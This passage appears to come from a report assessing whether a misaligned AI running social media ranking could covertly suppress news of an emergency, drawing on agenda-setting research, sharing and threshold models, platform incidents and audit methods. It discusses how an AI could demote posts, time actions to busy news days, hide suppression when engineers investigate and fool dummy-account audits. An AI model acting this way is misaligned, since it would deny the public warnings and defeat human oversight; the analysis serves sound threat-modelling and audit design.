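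These groups were tiny, and the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions to each version of the news, so the result depends on a handful of sessions. Random assignment still makes it better evidence of cause and effect than the Chapel Hill correlations. Iyengar and colleagues also found that when viewers judged the president's performance, they gave more weight to the problems they had seen on the news. If the same is true of an emergency, people who hear little about it may put less pressure on leaders to deal with it, even if they know it exists.

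A much larger experiment used real publications. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main trials. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area such as climate, immigration or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks they expected to be similar, then randomly chose one for the articles to appear in. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016.

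When an average of about three outlets published stories on a policy area, Americans wrote 13,166 more social media posts about it over the following week. That increase equals 62.7 per cent of a normal day's posts on the area, or roughly a tenth of a normal week's. On the first day, 3,287 more people than usual joined the discussion. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, and it had disappeared by the sixth day.

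King and colleagues measured what people wrote, not how important they considered the issue. What people write may be a more useful measure for public recognition, because others can see a post and learn that somebody else is worried. If a ranking system had hidden those articles from everyone, the discussion would presumably have stayed at the level of the control weeks, about 13,000 posts lower. Hiding them from only some people would have had a smaller effect. However, the trials excluded breaking news, and people might start talking about an alarming new event with much less help from journalists.

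### Disasters that coincided with the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India killed a reported 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The American ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster, which released US government relief. He made no declaration for the 1999 storm, and its victims received no relief from the US government.

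*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses this pair of storms to introduce a study of 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. About 19 per cent received relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, which acts only after an ambassador or another senior official has declared a disaster. Comparing relief for disasters that did and did not make the news would be misleading, because worse disasters attract both more coverage and more help. The economists therefore looked for something that changed coverage but was unrelated to the victims' needs.

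They used two such things, the Olympics and what they call news pressure. News pressure is the number of minutes that a typical network broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. An evening broadcast usually lasted half an hour, so longer top stories left less time for anything else.

| Circumstances | Chance of television coverage | Chance of US relief |
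|---|---:|---:|
| Disaster occurs during the Olympics | −5 points | −6 points |
| Top three stories take 2.4 minutes longer | −4 points | −3 points |

A fall of six percentage points from 19 percent is a loss of almost a third. Eisensee and Strömberg also estimate that a disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster at the busiest time for news had to kill about six times as many as one at the quietest time to have an equal chance.

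If busy news affected relief only by displacing coverage, dividing one effect by the other would show how much coverage matters. In the basic analysis, each extra minute for the top three stories cut the chance of coverage by 1.63 points and the chance of relief by 1.19:

0.0119 ÷ 0.0163 ≈ 0.73

By this estimate, appearing on the news raised a disaster's chance of relief by about 73 percentage points. A fuller analysis using both measures and adjusting for the numbers killed and affected gives 68 points, with a standard error of 25. These figures apply only to disasters that would make the news in a quiet week but not in a busy one. A catastrophe like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received relief without coverage, and many small disasters would have received none even with it. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect of coverage across all disasters is unlikely to exceed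 16 points.

The method fails if busy news reduced relief in some other way, for instance by distracting the officials who declare disasters. One result hints that this may have happened. Using the Olympics alone, the same division gives 1.1, which would mean that coverage raised the chance of relief by an impossible 110 percentage points. But the estimate is imprecise, so chance could easily explain it. The link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong when the researchers left out the most politically contentious Games. When they dropped the busiest third of each year's news, the estimates stayed similar but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

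This is strong evidence that a distraction can change the response to an emergency even if no one deletes reports about it. It is weaker evidence about public opinion, because the study does not show why coverage led to relief. Voters may have asked for action, or officials may have wanted to look good during the coverage.

Coverage also depended heavily on the type of disaster. The networks covered around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. For every person killed by a volcano, nearly 39,000 would have to die in a food shortage for the two disasters to have the same chance of coverage. An AI-caused emergency that developed gradually would probably resemble the food shortage, and it could get little attention even if nobody tried to hide it.

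### Attacks timed for busy news days

Someone who expects an action to bring bad publicity can also take it on a day when the news is already full. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, test whether the two sides in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict did this. They listed American political and sporting events between 2001 and 2011 whose dates were known in advance, and kept those that dominated the television news.

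Zhuravskaya (2017) reports in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, a summary of the research, that Israel attacked on 53.2 per cent of the days before such events and on 38.7 per cent of other days. There were also about 1.5 times as many victims per day before these events. The pattern appeared only in operations with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians. It did not appear in targeted killings, which the Israeli army considers too urgent to postpone, or in Palestinian attacks.

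The link was with the next day's news because coverage changes overnight. Reports on the day of an attack and the day after were equally likely to give the number of victims, but the later ones were much more likely to show funerals and interviews with relatives. Other big news on the day after an attack could therefore keep American viewers from seeing the most upsetting reports, even if they had already heard the death toll.

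A statistical pattern cannot show what commanders were thinking. Elections and inaugurations, for example, might have influenced Israeli plans for diplomatic reasons. But attacks were also more common before days when the networks ran long top stories on other subjects, and the army did consider its image. In 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, who was about to become its chief of staff, said the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them harder to photograph.

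The study suggests that a government with a lot at stake expected distraction to help, though it does not test whether the timing worked. An AI that wanted to hide something could use the same method without any access to ranking, by acting on a busy news day. If it controlled a feed, it would not have to wait for such a day, because it could promote whatever people already liked to watch. Governments have also created their own distractions by flooding social media with posts.

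### Problems people experience and problems they hear about

In 1978 the communication researcher Harold Zucker argued that coverage has the most influence on issues that people do not encounter in their own lives. Researchers call these issues unobtrusive, and those that people meet directly, such as rising food prices, obtrusive. This may be another reason why the edited newscasts in New Haven changed viewers' concern about defence and pollution but not inflation. Eisensee and Strömberg similarly suggest that the media may influence foreign policy more than domestic policy, because people know more about domestic problems at first hand.

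The same problem can be obtrusive in one place and unobtrusive elsewhere. People in Flint could see and smell that something was wrong with their tap water, while everyone else depended on journalists and social media to learn about it. This may be one reason national interest in the crisis rose so much later than local interest.

People might not experience an AI-caused emergency directly for a long time. If AI systems were quietly taking control of a company's servers, for example, the public would see no sign of it in their own lives. Ranking would matter most at that stage, and less once the harm reached people's homes or bank accounts.

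But people who experience a problem directly do not always know how widespread it is. Someone whose bank payment goes missing will probably assume that the bank has made a mistake, and may need to see reports from other customers before she suspects a wider failure. Coverage can therefore matter for obtrusive problems too, because people learn from it that others have the same trouble.

### From broadcasts to personal feeds

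The disaster study depends on a fixed half-hour of news that millions of people watched together. A feed has no fixed length, but people eventually stop scrolling, so one subject can still displace another. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) report in their survey of social media research, *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, that a small fraction of content gets most of the engagement and that spikes of attention usually last only hours or days. Crowding out therefore seems at least as likely on a feed as on television, especially for a slow emergency that has to attract attention repeatedly.

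The experiment on X described earlier is the most direct recent test of agenda setting by a feed. Switching the algorithm on changed which policy issues people considered priorities. The trial by King and colleagues took place almost entirely before Twitter began ranking its timeline in 2016. It shows that a few articles can start a discussion on social media when feeds are mostly chronological. A ranked feed might spread the same discussion further or stop it early.

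A feed can also influence which aspects of an issue people notice. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers moved on from the salience of issues to the salience of their attributes, meaning the features that coverage emphasises. A feed could show plenty of posts about a chemical leak but favour jokes and political quarrels over reports of who was ill, and counting the posts would not reveal this.

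The main objection to applying agenda setting to feeds is that people's own interests determine what they see. A football fan gets posts about football because she likes them. Unlike the newspapers that Chapel Hill's voters read, a feed adapts to each reader. A close match between someone's feed and her priorities is therefore very weak evidence that the feed set those priorities. Di Marco and colleagues note that ranking and interface design make it hard to separate what users prefer from what the system does.

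This objection is strong against studies that only compare feeds with opinions, but much weaker against the experiment on X, where the researchers assigned feeds at random. It is also weaker for new events. Nobody had a record of clicking on stories about Ferguson before August 2014, so a ranking system had to guess from how people had reacted to other stories. Someone who usually skips news about the police might still want to know that there are armoured vehicles in the next town.

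Ferguson looks like a case of crowding out, with the Ice Bucket Challenge in place of the Olympics. Although the protests filled Tufekci's Twitter feed, her friends' interest was evidently not enough to get them into her Facebook feed. But people use the two sites differently, and the challenge was unusually good at getting reactions. Participants named friends to go next, which gave those friends a personal reason to watch and respond. Interest and ranking worked together, and comparing the two sites cannot separate their effects.

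Facebook's records might show whether the Ice Bucket Challenge drew attention away from the Ferguson protests. The challenge was already spreading, for unrelated reasons, before the shooting on 9 August. A researcher could compare users who had many friends already taking part with users who did not, and check which group saw and shared less about the protests. The two groups would have to be alike in race, age and interest in politics, since a user with few black friends might have seen little about Ferguson anyway.

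## How partial suppression can slow or stop the spread of news

Premise 3 is that an AI could hold back a story by hiding only some of the posts about it. Whether this would work depends on how the story spreads and what people need to know before they act. Sometimes they only need to hear about the danger, but sometimes they also need to see that others are worried.

### Spread by sharing

Suppose each person who sees a story brings it to R new people on average, by reposting it or sending a link. Epidemiologists describe infections in the same way. One viewer leads to Rⁿ new viewers in the nth round of sharing, so each round is larger than the last if R is above 1 and smaller if R is below 1.

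If demotion removes a share s of these exposures, each viewer brings only R(1 − s) others. For a story with R = 1.3, hiding 30 per cent of exposures gives 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and the story dies out. Starting from one viewer, it reaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.91), or about 11 people in all. For a story with R = 3, the same demotion gives 2.1, so the story keeps growing, but it takes 19 rounds instead of 13 to reach a million new viewers per round.

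Demotion stops the growth only if it hides more than 1 − 1/R of the exposures. The table's figures are calculated for stories that each start with one viewer and never run out of people who haven't heard them.

| R | Share of exposures to hide to stop growth | Rounds to a million new viewers, nothing hidden | Rounds with 30% hidden |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3 | 23% | 53 | Never |
| 1.5 | 33% | 35 | 284 |
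| 2 | 50% | 20 | 42 |
| 3 | 67% | 13 | 19 |

Mild demotion can therefore stop a weak story but only delays a strong one. It can delay a story of middling strength for so long that it effectively stops it. If a round takes two hours, the story with R = 1.5 takes about three days to spread without demotion and more than three weeks with it. Demotion delays the strongest story in the table by only 12 hours.

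Even a strong story can fail to spread widely if each post circulates for a limited time. The 48-hour limit reported for X allows 12 rounds of four hours each. With R = 3, the twelfth round would bring about 531,000 new viewers without demotion and about 7,400 with it, because the 30 per cent loss repeats in every round (0.7¹² is about 0.014). The news could still spread if people kept writing new posts about it, as they probably would if it were urgent.

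Luck also matters when only one person has the story. If the number of new viewers each viewer brings varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), a story with R = 3 has a 6 per cent chance of dying out by chance. Hiding 30 per cent of exposures raises that to 18 per cent. If three witnesses post independently, the chance that all three posts die out is still below 1 per cent.

### Starting with a large audience

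A broadcaster or a popular account changes the result by supplying many viewers at once. If N people see the story at the start and R is below 1, the total audience is

N ÷ (1 − R)

With R at 0.91, a news bulletin that 500,000 people watched would lead to a total of about 5.6 million viewers, even though each round would add fewer new viewers than the last. The real total would be lower because this calculation ignores overlap between audiences. A large initial audience also shortens the delay that demotion causes for a story that spreads strongly. With R = 3 and 100,000 initial viewers, the story first gains a million new viewers in the third round, and demotion delays that by only one round.

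A ranking system can't reduce the audience of a television bulletin, but it can demote a newspaper's or celebrity's post. If it hides 30 per cent of exposures both at the start and in each later round, a story with R = 0.9 reaches about 1.9N people instead of 10N.

On Twitter, large audiences seem to have mattered more than long chains of sharing. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), Goel, Anderson and colleagues traced about a billion cascades between July 2011 and July 2012. Each cascade began when someone posted a link to a news story, video, picture or petition, and it included everyone who posted the link afterwards. The average cascade contained 1.3 posts. Only about one in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

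Goel and colleagues measured the average number of steps between any two people in a cascade to see how the large cascades had grown. If everyone reposts directly from one account, the average is about 2, and long chains of sharing raise it. For pictures and videos, this average was typically below 3, even in cascades of 10,000 posts or more. News stories had longer chains, but the size of the largest single broadcast was still the best guide to how popular an item became.

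The researchers then simulated sharing on a network of 25 million people, in which a few accounts had up to a million followers. The version that best matched Twitter had an R of about 0.5. Most stories stopped spreading almost at once, but occasionally one reached an account with a huge following. A story can therefore become large without R ever exceeding 1, which makes the distinction between stories that demotion stops and stories that it only delays less clear. A suppressor could also greatly reduce the spread of news by demoting a small number of posts by the largest accounts.

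Petitions spread through longer chains, typically of 7 to 8 steps. Goel and his co-authors suspect this was because few large accounts shared them. A warning that only residents are posting would probably spread in a similar way, so demotion could reduce its audience at several steps. These cascades date from before Twitter began ranking its timeline in 2016, so chains on today's feeds may look different.

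### Estimates from false election stories

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, give more realistic figures for how much partial suppression might achieve. They fitted a model to about 10 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of false or misleading claims about the 2020 US election. In the model, a topic becomes more visible when people with many followers post about it and then fades. The number of posts in each five-minute interval depends on how visible the topic was in the previous interval.

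The researchers wanted to know how well platforms could limit misinformation, but the same calculation applies to true stories. In one set of simulations, they reduced the number of followers exposed to each post. They meant this to represent "nudges" that make people share less, but it also models partial suppression well.

| Exposures removed | Fall in posts in the simulations (89% credible interval) | Fall given by the simple formula with R = 0.77 |
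|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 15.2% (3 to 24.3) | 14% |
| 10% | 26.4% (18.1 to 33.5) | 25% |
| 20% | 40.3% (34 to 45.1) | 40% |
| 40% | 55.6% (50.9 to 59.0) | 57% |

The last column compares N ÷ (1 − R(1 − s)) with N ÷ (1 − R). Setting R to 0.77 fits the simulations well, but that value isn't a measurement of how people share. Still, the close fit suggests that both models work for the same reason, because people who never see a post can't pass it on. Removing a tenth of exposures reduces a story's posts by about a quarter, while removing four-tenths leaves almost half of them.

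Bak-Coleman and colleagues also simulated a "circuit breaker" that reduces a topic's virality by 10 per cent four hours after the burst begins. It cut posts by about 45 per cent. The 10 per cent reduction is larger than it sounds because their measure of virality uses logarithms. Reducing the logarithm of a million by 10 per cent gives the logarithm of about 250,000, so the reduction can be like losing three-quarters of an audience.

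In the simulations, removing every post on a topic after half an hour cut the total by 94 per cent, compared with 56 per cent after four hours. Fact-checkers need time to find a claim and decide whether it is false, but an AI that already knew about an emergency could prepare to demote posts about it before anyone had written one.

Suppressing the first burst might also reduce later discussion. About a quarter of all posts on these topics came after the largest burst, and bigger bursts led to more discussion afterwards. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors estimate that later posts would fall by a similar proportion to the burst itself, if suppression did not change the relationship between burst size and later discussion.

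Nobody has tested these estimates by experiment, and they cover only one platform. The researchers left out false claims about Dominion voting machines, and they expected their model to fail where news coverage was driving people to post. An emergency that reached the evening news would be such a case, so the figures are most useful for the period before journalists take up a story.

### How a growing emergency changes the numbers

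R is unlikely to stay constant when an emergency is getting worse. Suppose it starts at 1 and rises by 0.05 a day as more people fall ill. Without demotion, the story starts to grow almost immediately. With 30 per cent of exposures hidden, it starts to grow about nine days later, when R passes 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. The AI could hide more exposures as R rose, but by the time R reached 3, it would have to hide two-thirds of them to keep the story from growing.

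Worried people also look for information themselves, as Flint's residents did. If 100 people discover the problem on their own in each round, and each viewer brings in an average of 0.91 others, the story settles at about 100 ÷ 0.09, or 1,100 new viewers per round. Demotion would keep the story small without ending it. Independent discovery provides this protection only if people can notice the problem without seeing the story.

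Demotion could also do more harm than the model suggests, because people don't always believe the first report they see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues assume one exposure is enough to make someone share a post, but point out that people often adopt a belief or behaviour only after several of their contacts have. If a person needs to see two particular posts before she believes a warning, and the ranking system has a 30 per cent chance of hiding each one, her chance of seeing both falls by about half (0.7² = 0.49).

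### Knowing that others know

People who believe a warning may still not act alone. A resident who refuses to pay her water bill may lose her supply unless thousands of others join her, in which case they may get the pipes replaced. To act together, each resident needs to know that the others are angry and that they know the anger is shared. Economists and philosophers call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

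The political scientist Michael Chwe showed in a 1999 article, *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, why a group may not act even when everyone in it knows that enough people are willing. Suppose four neighbours, Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee, are each willing to protest only if at least three of the four do. Ana and Cal each talk to Ben and Dee, but Ana and Cal never talk to each other, and neither do Ben and Dee.

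Ana knows that she, Ben and Dee are all willing, which makes three. But Ben doesn't know about Dee. He will come only if he has heard that Cal is willing, and Ana doesn't know whether Cal is. Ana therefore can't count on Ben, or on Dee for the same reason, so she stays home. The other three reason the same way. Nobody protests, although all four know that enough people are willing.

If Ana, Ben and Cal all talked to one another instead, and Dee talked only to Ana, there would still be four friendships, but Ana, Ben and Cal would each know that the other two were willing and that all three knew it, so they could protest. A group chat or a public meeting creates this kind of knowledge, while sending the same information in separate private messages may not.

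Chwe's result depends on people acting only when they are sure of enough support. If Ana thought Cal was probably willing, she might take the risk. Some people also don't need others' support, such as a regulator with the power to close a chemical plant, who can act as soon as she believes one good report.

### Personal feeds without manipulation

A personalised feed works more like the separate conversations than the group chat, because people can't see what is in their neighbours' feeds. So these feeds could weaken common knowledge even if nobody manipulates the ranking. Chronological feeds could do the same, because their contents depend on whom each person follows.

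Platforms partly make up for this with public counts. Anyone who sees a post with two million views learns that many others have seen it too, and newspaper readers never had such an exact figure. Trending lists and comments help in the same way. But demoting a post lowers its counts as well as the number of people who see it. A nurse's warning with 40 views looks like something nobody cares about, even to a reader who believes it.

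There is moderate evidence that people respond to what others are doing. Showing friends' faces made Facebook's 2010 voting notice slightly more effective, but voting is a familiar act that needs no coordination. The feed experiments on X and Facebook are not much help here because they measured what people saw and thought, not what people believed others had seen. Personalized feeds plausibly weaken common knowledge, but nobody has shown by how much.

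### Thresholds for joining in

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join a collective action, such as a riot, before she does. He imagines 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins him, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter. A newspaper might describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

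Granovetter writes r for the proportion of people who have joined and F(r) for the proportion whose thresholds are no higher than r. At each step, r becomes F(r), until r stops changing. If demotion means that people see only a share 1 − s of those who have joined, r becomes F((1 − s)r) instead.

Suppose 5 per cent of a town will protest regardless of what anyone else does. The table shows how many people end up protesting, depending on whether the thresholds of the other 95 per cent are spread evenly over a wide or a narrow range.

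| Share of protesters hidden from view | Other thresholds run from 0 to 100% | Other thresholds run from 0 to 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 100% |
| 30% | 15% | 100% |
| 60% | 8% | 21% |

In the more cautious town, hiding 10 per cent of the protesters keeps most people at home, even if they all know about the danger. In the other town, hiding 30 per cent slows the protest without reducing its final size. The pattern is similar to the one for sharing, but here suppression affects people who already know the news.

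Granovetter assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly, but people in real crowds sometimes act too early or too late. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested how such errors change the outcome. A little randomness largely removed the extreme sensitivity to one missing person. It also sometimes started a protest in groups where nobody was willing to go first. Both effects were much stronger in larger groups.

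A suppressor therefore couldn't rely on silencing a single early protester in a large city. But Macy and Evtushenko were repairing small gaps in the range of thresholds, not making every protest look smaller to everyone. They also note that people may see only how many of their own contacts have joined. Someone whose friends are all cautious may think nothing is happening while thousands march elsewhere, and a feed that hid the march wouldn't correct her.

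### When people expect manipulation

The discussion so far has assumed that people take what they see at face value, but in the model in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013), citizens know that the government may be manipulating their information. The government falls if enough citizens act against it. Each citizen has imperfect information about how strong the government is, and the government can spend resources to make itself look stronger. Citizens can't tell a strong government from a weaker one that has done this. A citizen who suspects that the government is weak must still guess whether enough others suspect it too.

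A simpler example shows how suspicion limits manipulation. Suppose there are rumours of a danger, which is equally likely to be real or not. Protesting is worthwhile only if the chance that it is real is above one in three and most other people protest too. A false rumour always leaves the feed quiet. A real danger fills the feed with reports, unless the ranking system hides it, which it does for a share h of real dangers. When the feed is quiet, the chance that the danger is real is

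0.5h ÷ (0.5h + 0.5) = h ÷ (1 + h)

If people believe that the system hides one in five real dangers, they put the chance of danger at 17 per cent when their feed is quiet, and they stay at home. If they believe it hides four in five, they put the chance at 44 per cent. A quiet feed then no longer reassures them, and they may protest if they expect others to reason the same way. Each act of suppression therefore achieves less when everybody suspects the censor.

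Covert control removes most of this protection. If people believe that h is zero, a quiet feed convinces them there is no danger, even if the system is hiding every real one. General distrust of platforms would help somewhat, but people can't easily adjust for a bias whose size they don't know. People who suspect their feeds as readily as TikTok's users did in January 2026 would be harder to keep quiet in a real emergency, but also more likely to act on false alarms.

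## Whether suppression by ranking would be noticed

People can discount a quiet feed only if they suspect something is missing from it. Premise 4 is that users, publishers, the platform's own staff and outside researchers would all miss the suppression for as long as it needed to last. Their chances of catching it differ because a user sees one feed, a publisher sees how its own stories perform, engineers see totals for the whole platform, and researchers see what they can collect themselves or get from the company.

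### Users and publishers in Canada

In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which requires large platforms to negotiate payments to Canadian news organisations. Meta had threatened to remove news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead, and by 9 August it had removed both Canadian and foreign outlets' news there. During one of the country's deadliest wildfire seasons, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau publicly urged the company to relent.

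A year later, most Canadians did not know about the block. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) reports a survey of 1,463 adults, in which 22 per cent knew that Facebook and Instagram had banned news. Among users of the platforms, 35 per cent knew, and even among people who said they used them for news, only about half did. The first two figures don't quite fit together, because the survey also found that 86 per cent of Canadians used at least one of the platforms every month, and 35 per cent of that group would be 30 per cent of the population. The Observatory may have defined users more narrowly in one place.

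This ignorance is striking because Meta had announced the policy and politicians had argued about it in public, whereas an AI suppressing a story would announce nothing. The block may have stayed obscure partly because reports about it were news and so could not appear on Facebook. Many people also seem not to have felt anything was missing. About 70 per cent of Facebook users said they still used it to read, watch, hear or share news.

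People did not make up the loss on other social media either. Likes, comments and shares on posts by Canadian news outlets fell by 85 per cent on Facebook and Instagram and by 43 per cent across five large platforms. Engagement with the outlets rose by 24 per cent on TikTok but fell by 22 per cent on YouTube. The Observatory did not measure whether people turned on the radio or went straight to newspapers' websites.

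Some users got round the block. In Facebook groups about Canadian politics, the number of screenshots of news articles tripled within four months, and the screenshots drew as much engagement as links to articles had before the block. Other people posted slightly altered web addresses and explained how to correct them. Users knew they needed a workaround because Facebook visibly refused the links. A user whose post has been demoted gets no such signal, and an AI that can read images could demote the screenshots too.

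But the survey asked about a policy, not a particular event. Someone who has never heard of the block might still notice that her feed has nothing about a fire she can smell. The Canadian evidence therefore supports premise 4 better for distant or invisible emergencies than for local ones.

Publishers noticed at once when Meta blocked news in Canada in August 2023. Within weeks, the public broadcaster CBC and two industry associations had filed a competition complaint. By 2024, 212 of the 713 local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting on any platform. Publishers would find it much harder to notice the suppression of one subject. If stories about contaminated water brought in 2 per cent of a newspaper's social media traffic and an AI hid 30 per cent of them, total traffic would fall by only 0.6 per cent. An editor who looked at those stories alone would see a larger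 drop, but might attribute it to readers losing interest. Several newspapers could find a pattern by comparing their figures, but only if one of them had a reason to suggest it.

### Facebook's ranking failure

Facebook automatically demotes several kinds of post, including those from accounts that have repeatedly shared claims its fact-checkers rejected. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on an internal report, explains that the demotion was failing and that views of posts from these accounts had risen by up to 30 per cent. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

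The public found out at the end of that month, when The Verge published details from the leaked report. Meta confirmed that a software bug was responsible. Its spokesman said staff had detected problems on five occasions and that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, points out that the spokesman gave no data to support this. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until the surge.

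This failure gives some support to premise 4. About five months passed between the first sign of trouble and the repair, and the public did not know about the failure during that time. In a fast emergency, suppression could succeed in much less time. Nothing concealed the bug, whereas a misaligned AI might conceal its suppression, for instance by reducing it whenever engineers began to investigate.

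It also counts against premise 4, because the engineers saw the surge early even though it affected only some kinds of post. Staff who suspected sabotage could switch to an older or simpler ranking system before they understood what was wrong. The internal report reached a journalist about a week after it began circulating inside the company, so an AI would have to hide its suppression from people who could leak even a vague suspicion.

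How reassuring this is depends on what the staff are monitoring. Facebook could see misinformation rise because fact-checkers had already identified the accounts spreading it and the company was tracking views of their posts. No company would already be tracking posts about a new chemical leak, so staff might not be alerted if views of those posts fell by 30 per cent. There might also be fewer human staff by then. If AI agents wrote the ranking code and read the alerts, as some developers want, the AI suppressing the posts could be the first to see the evidence. Keeping the feeds of a small group of users outside the AI's control, and having people check the results, would make that kind of concealment much harder.

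### The dispute over TikTok's US feed

Users can also be quick to suspect suppression that did not happen. After TikTok's US takeover in January 2026, people complained about the treatment of videos about immigration raids, but they also said that videos criticising Donald Trump were getting no views, that their feeds had become less political, and that the app blocked private messages containing the name of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In the Los Angeles Times' *As Newsom slams suppression of anti-Trump content, TikTok blames a technical glitch* (2026), a freelance writer said that TikTok had marked two of his political videos "ineligible for recommendation".

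California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review, and his office said it had independently confirmed instances of suppression. The office did not elaborate, according to Telegraph India's *California governor Gavin Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing anti-Trump content*. Black Enterprise's *California To Investigate TikTok Over Reports of Censorship On Anti-Trump Content* (2026) describes one test, in which the office tried to send a message containing "Epstein" and received a warning that the message might break TikTok's rules.

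TikTok said a power cut at a data centre had caused the outage and made some videos appear to have no views. The company denied changing its algorithm or content rules. It also said it had no rule against the name "Epstein" and was fixing the fault that blocked the messages.

The evidence supports TikTok's explanation of the missing views. Reason (2026) notes that posts by the National Football League also showed zero views, which fits the fall across all subjects that Good Authority found. TikTok admitted that messages had been blocked, but outsiders could not establish the cause because they had no access to private messages. Good Authority also could not directly test whether individual feeds had become less political. Nobody seems to have explained the labels on the writer's two videos. California's justice department would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

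TikTok's users noticed a near-total loss of views within about a day, so an AI probably could not hide suppression that heavy. But many of them were wrong about the cause. Good Authority warns that false accusations may reduce the harm that real censorship does to a company's reputation, because people will accuse the company anyway. False accusations could also help an AI hide suppression, since the first accurate complaint would look much like the mistaken ones before it.

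Few people left TikTok out of anger. The Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) cites the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which found that daily uninstalls rose by 130 per cent after the takeover, but average daily users still grew by 2 per cent.

### Audits from outside

An audit is a test of a ranking system by people outside the team that runs it. The code X has published would not be enough for an audit because it leaves out the trained parameters, so researchers try to record what appears in feeds.

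One way to look for suppression by ranking is to create dummy accounts that behave like particular kinds of people. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) describes 381 runs with such accounts, set up as if in New York, Texas and Georgia. They encountered more than 340,000 videos over 27 weeks. Each account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then scrolled through its recommendations for six days, according to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. The Texas accounts lost their connection during the summer, so weeks of their data are missing. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) used about 200 dummy accounts in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* to study how a user's interests affect the news TikTok shows her.

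Researchers can make two dummy accounts that differ in only one respect, which is impossible with real people. But an AI might recognise the accounts by their mechanical behaviour and give them a normal feed. Williams and Carroll trained language models that learned to do something similar, manipulating the few susceptible users and behaving well with the rest.

Real users can instead donate their data, usually by downloading their activity records from the platform and sending them to researchers. Good Authority asked its readers to do this with their TikTok records. Donated data can cover what people do on their phones, but volunteers may not be typical users, and researchers depend on the platform to provide accurate records.

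Browser extensions, like those used in the experiments on X, record posts as they appear on the screen, so researchers don't have to rely on the platform's records. An AI would also find it harder to single out real people than dummy accounts. But a desktop browser extension can't record what someone scrolls through in a phone app.

Large amounts of data can also produce false alarms. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April 2026. The accounts took opposing sides on immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. When the researchers treated every hourly count as a separate observation, one side of the Israel–Palestine dispute seemed to get less reach for its number of followers. By that calculation, chance alone would produce such a difference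 less than once in 10¹⁴⁶ tries.

But a video's count at three o'clock is nearly the same as its count at two. The 173,050 hourly counts for relevant videos contained about as much information as 960 independent videos, and those came from only a few dozen accounts. When Ibrahim and Girmay compared whole accounts, the difference disappeared. They also shuffled the accounts between the two sides at random to remove any real difference. Pooling the hourly counts still indicated a difference in 95 per cent of the shuffles, while comparing accounts did so in about 4 per cent.

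This is good evidence against very heavy suppression of one side, but substantial suppression is still possible. On Israel and Palestine, the data could not rule out that, if one account were picked at random from each side, the account from one particular side would have greater reach about three-quarters of the time. The study also compared accounts in general, so it would probably miss the demotion of a few posts about one event.

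### How many feeds an audit needs

Suppose a story would normally appear in 10 per cent of feeds, and an AI hides it from 30 per cent of the people who would have seen it. It now appears in 7 per cent. To detect this, an auditor could compare a group of suppressed feeds with a group of untouched ones. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of feeds with the story, the number needed in each group is roughly

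n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With 10 and 7 per cent, this comes to

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,350

An academic team could recruit that many people. The number rises quickly for a story that few people would have seen anyway.

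| Share of feeds with the story, untouched | Share with 30% of exposures hidden | Feeds needed in each group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 7% | 1,350 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 14,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 148,000 |

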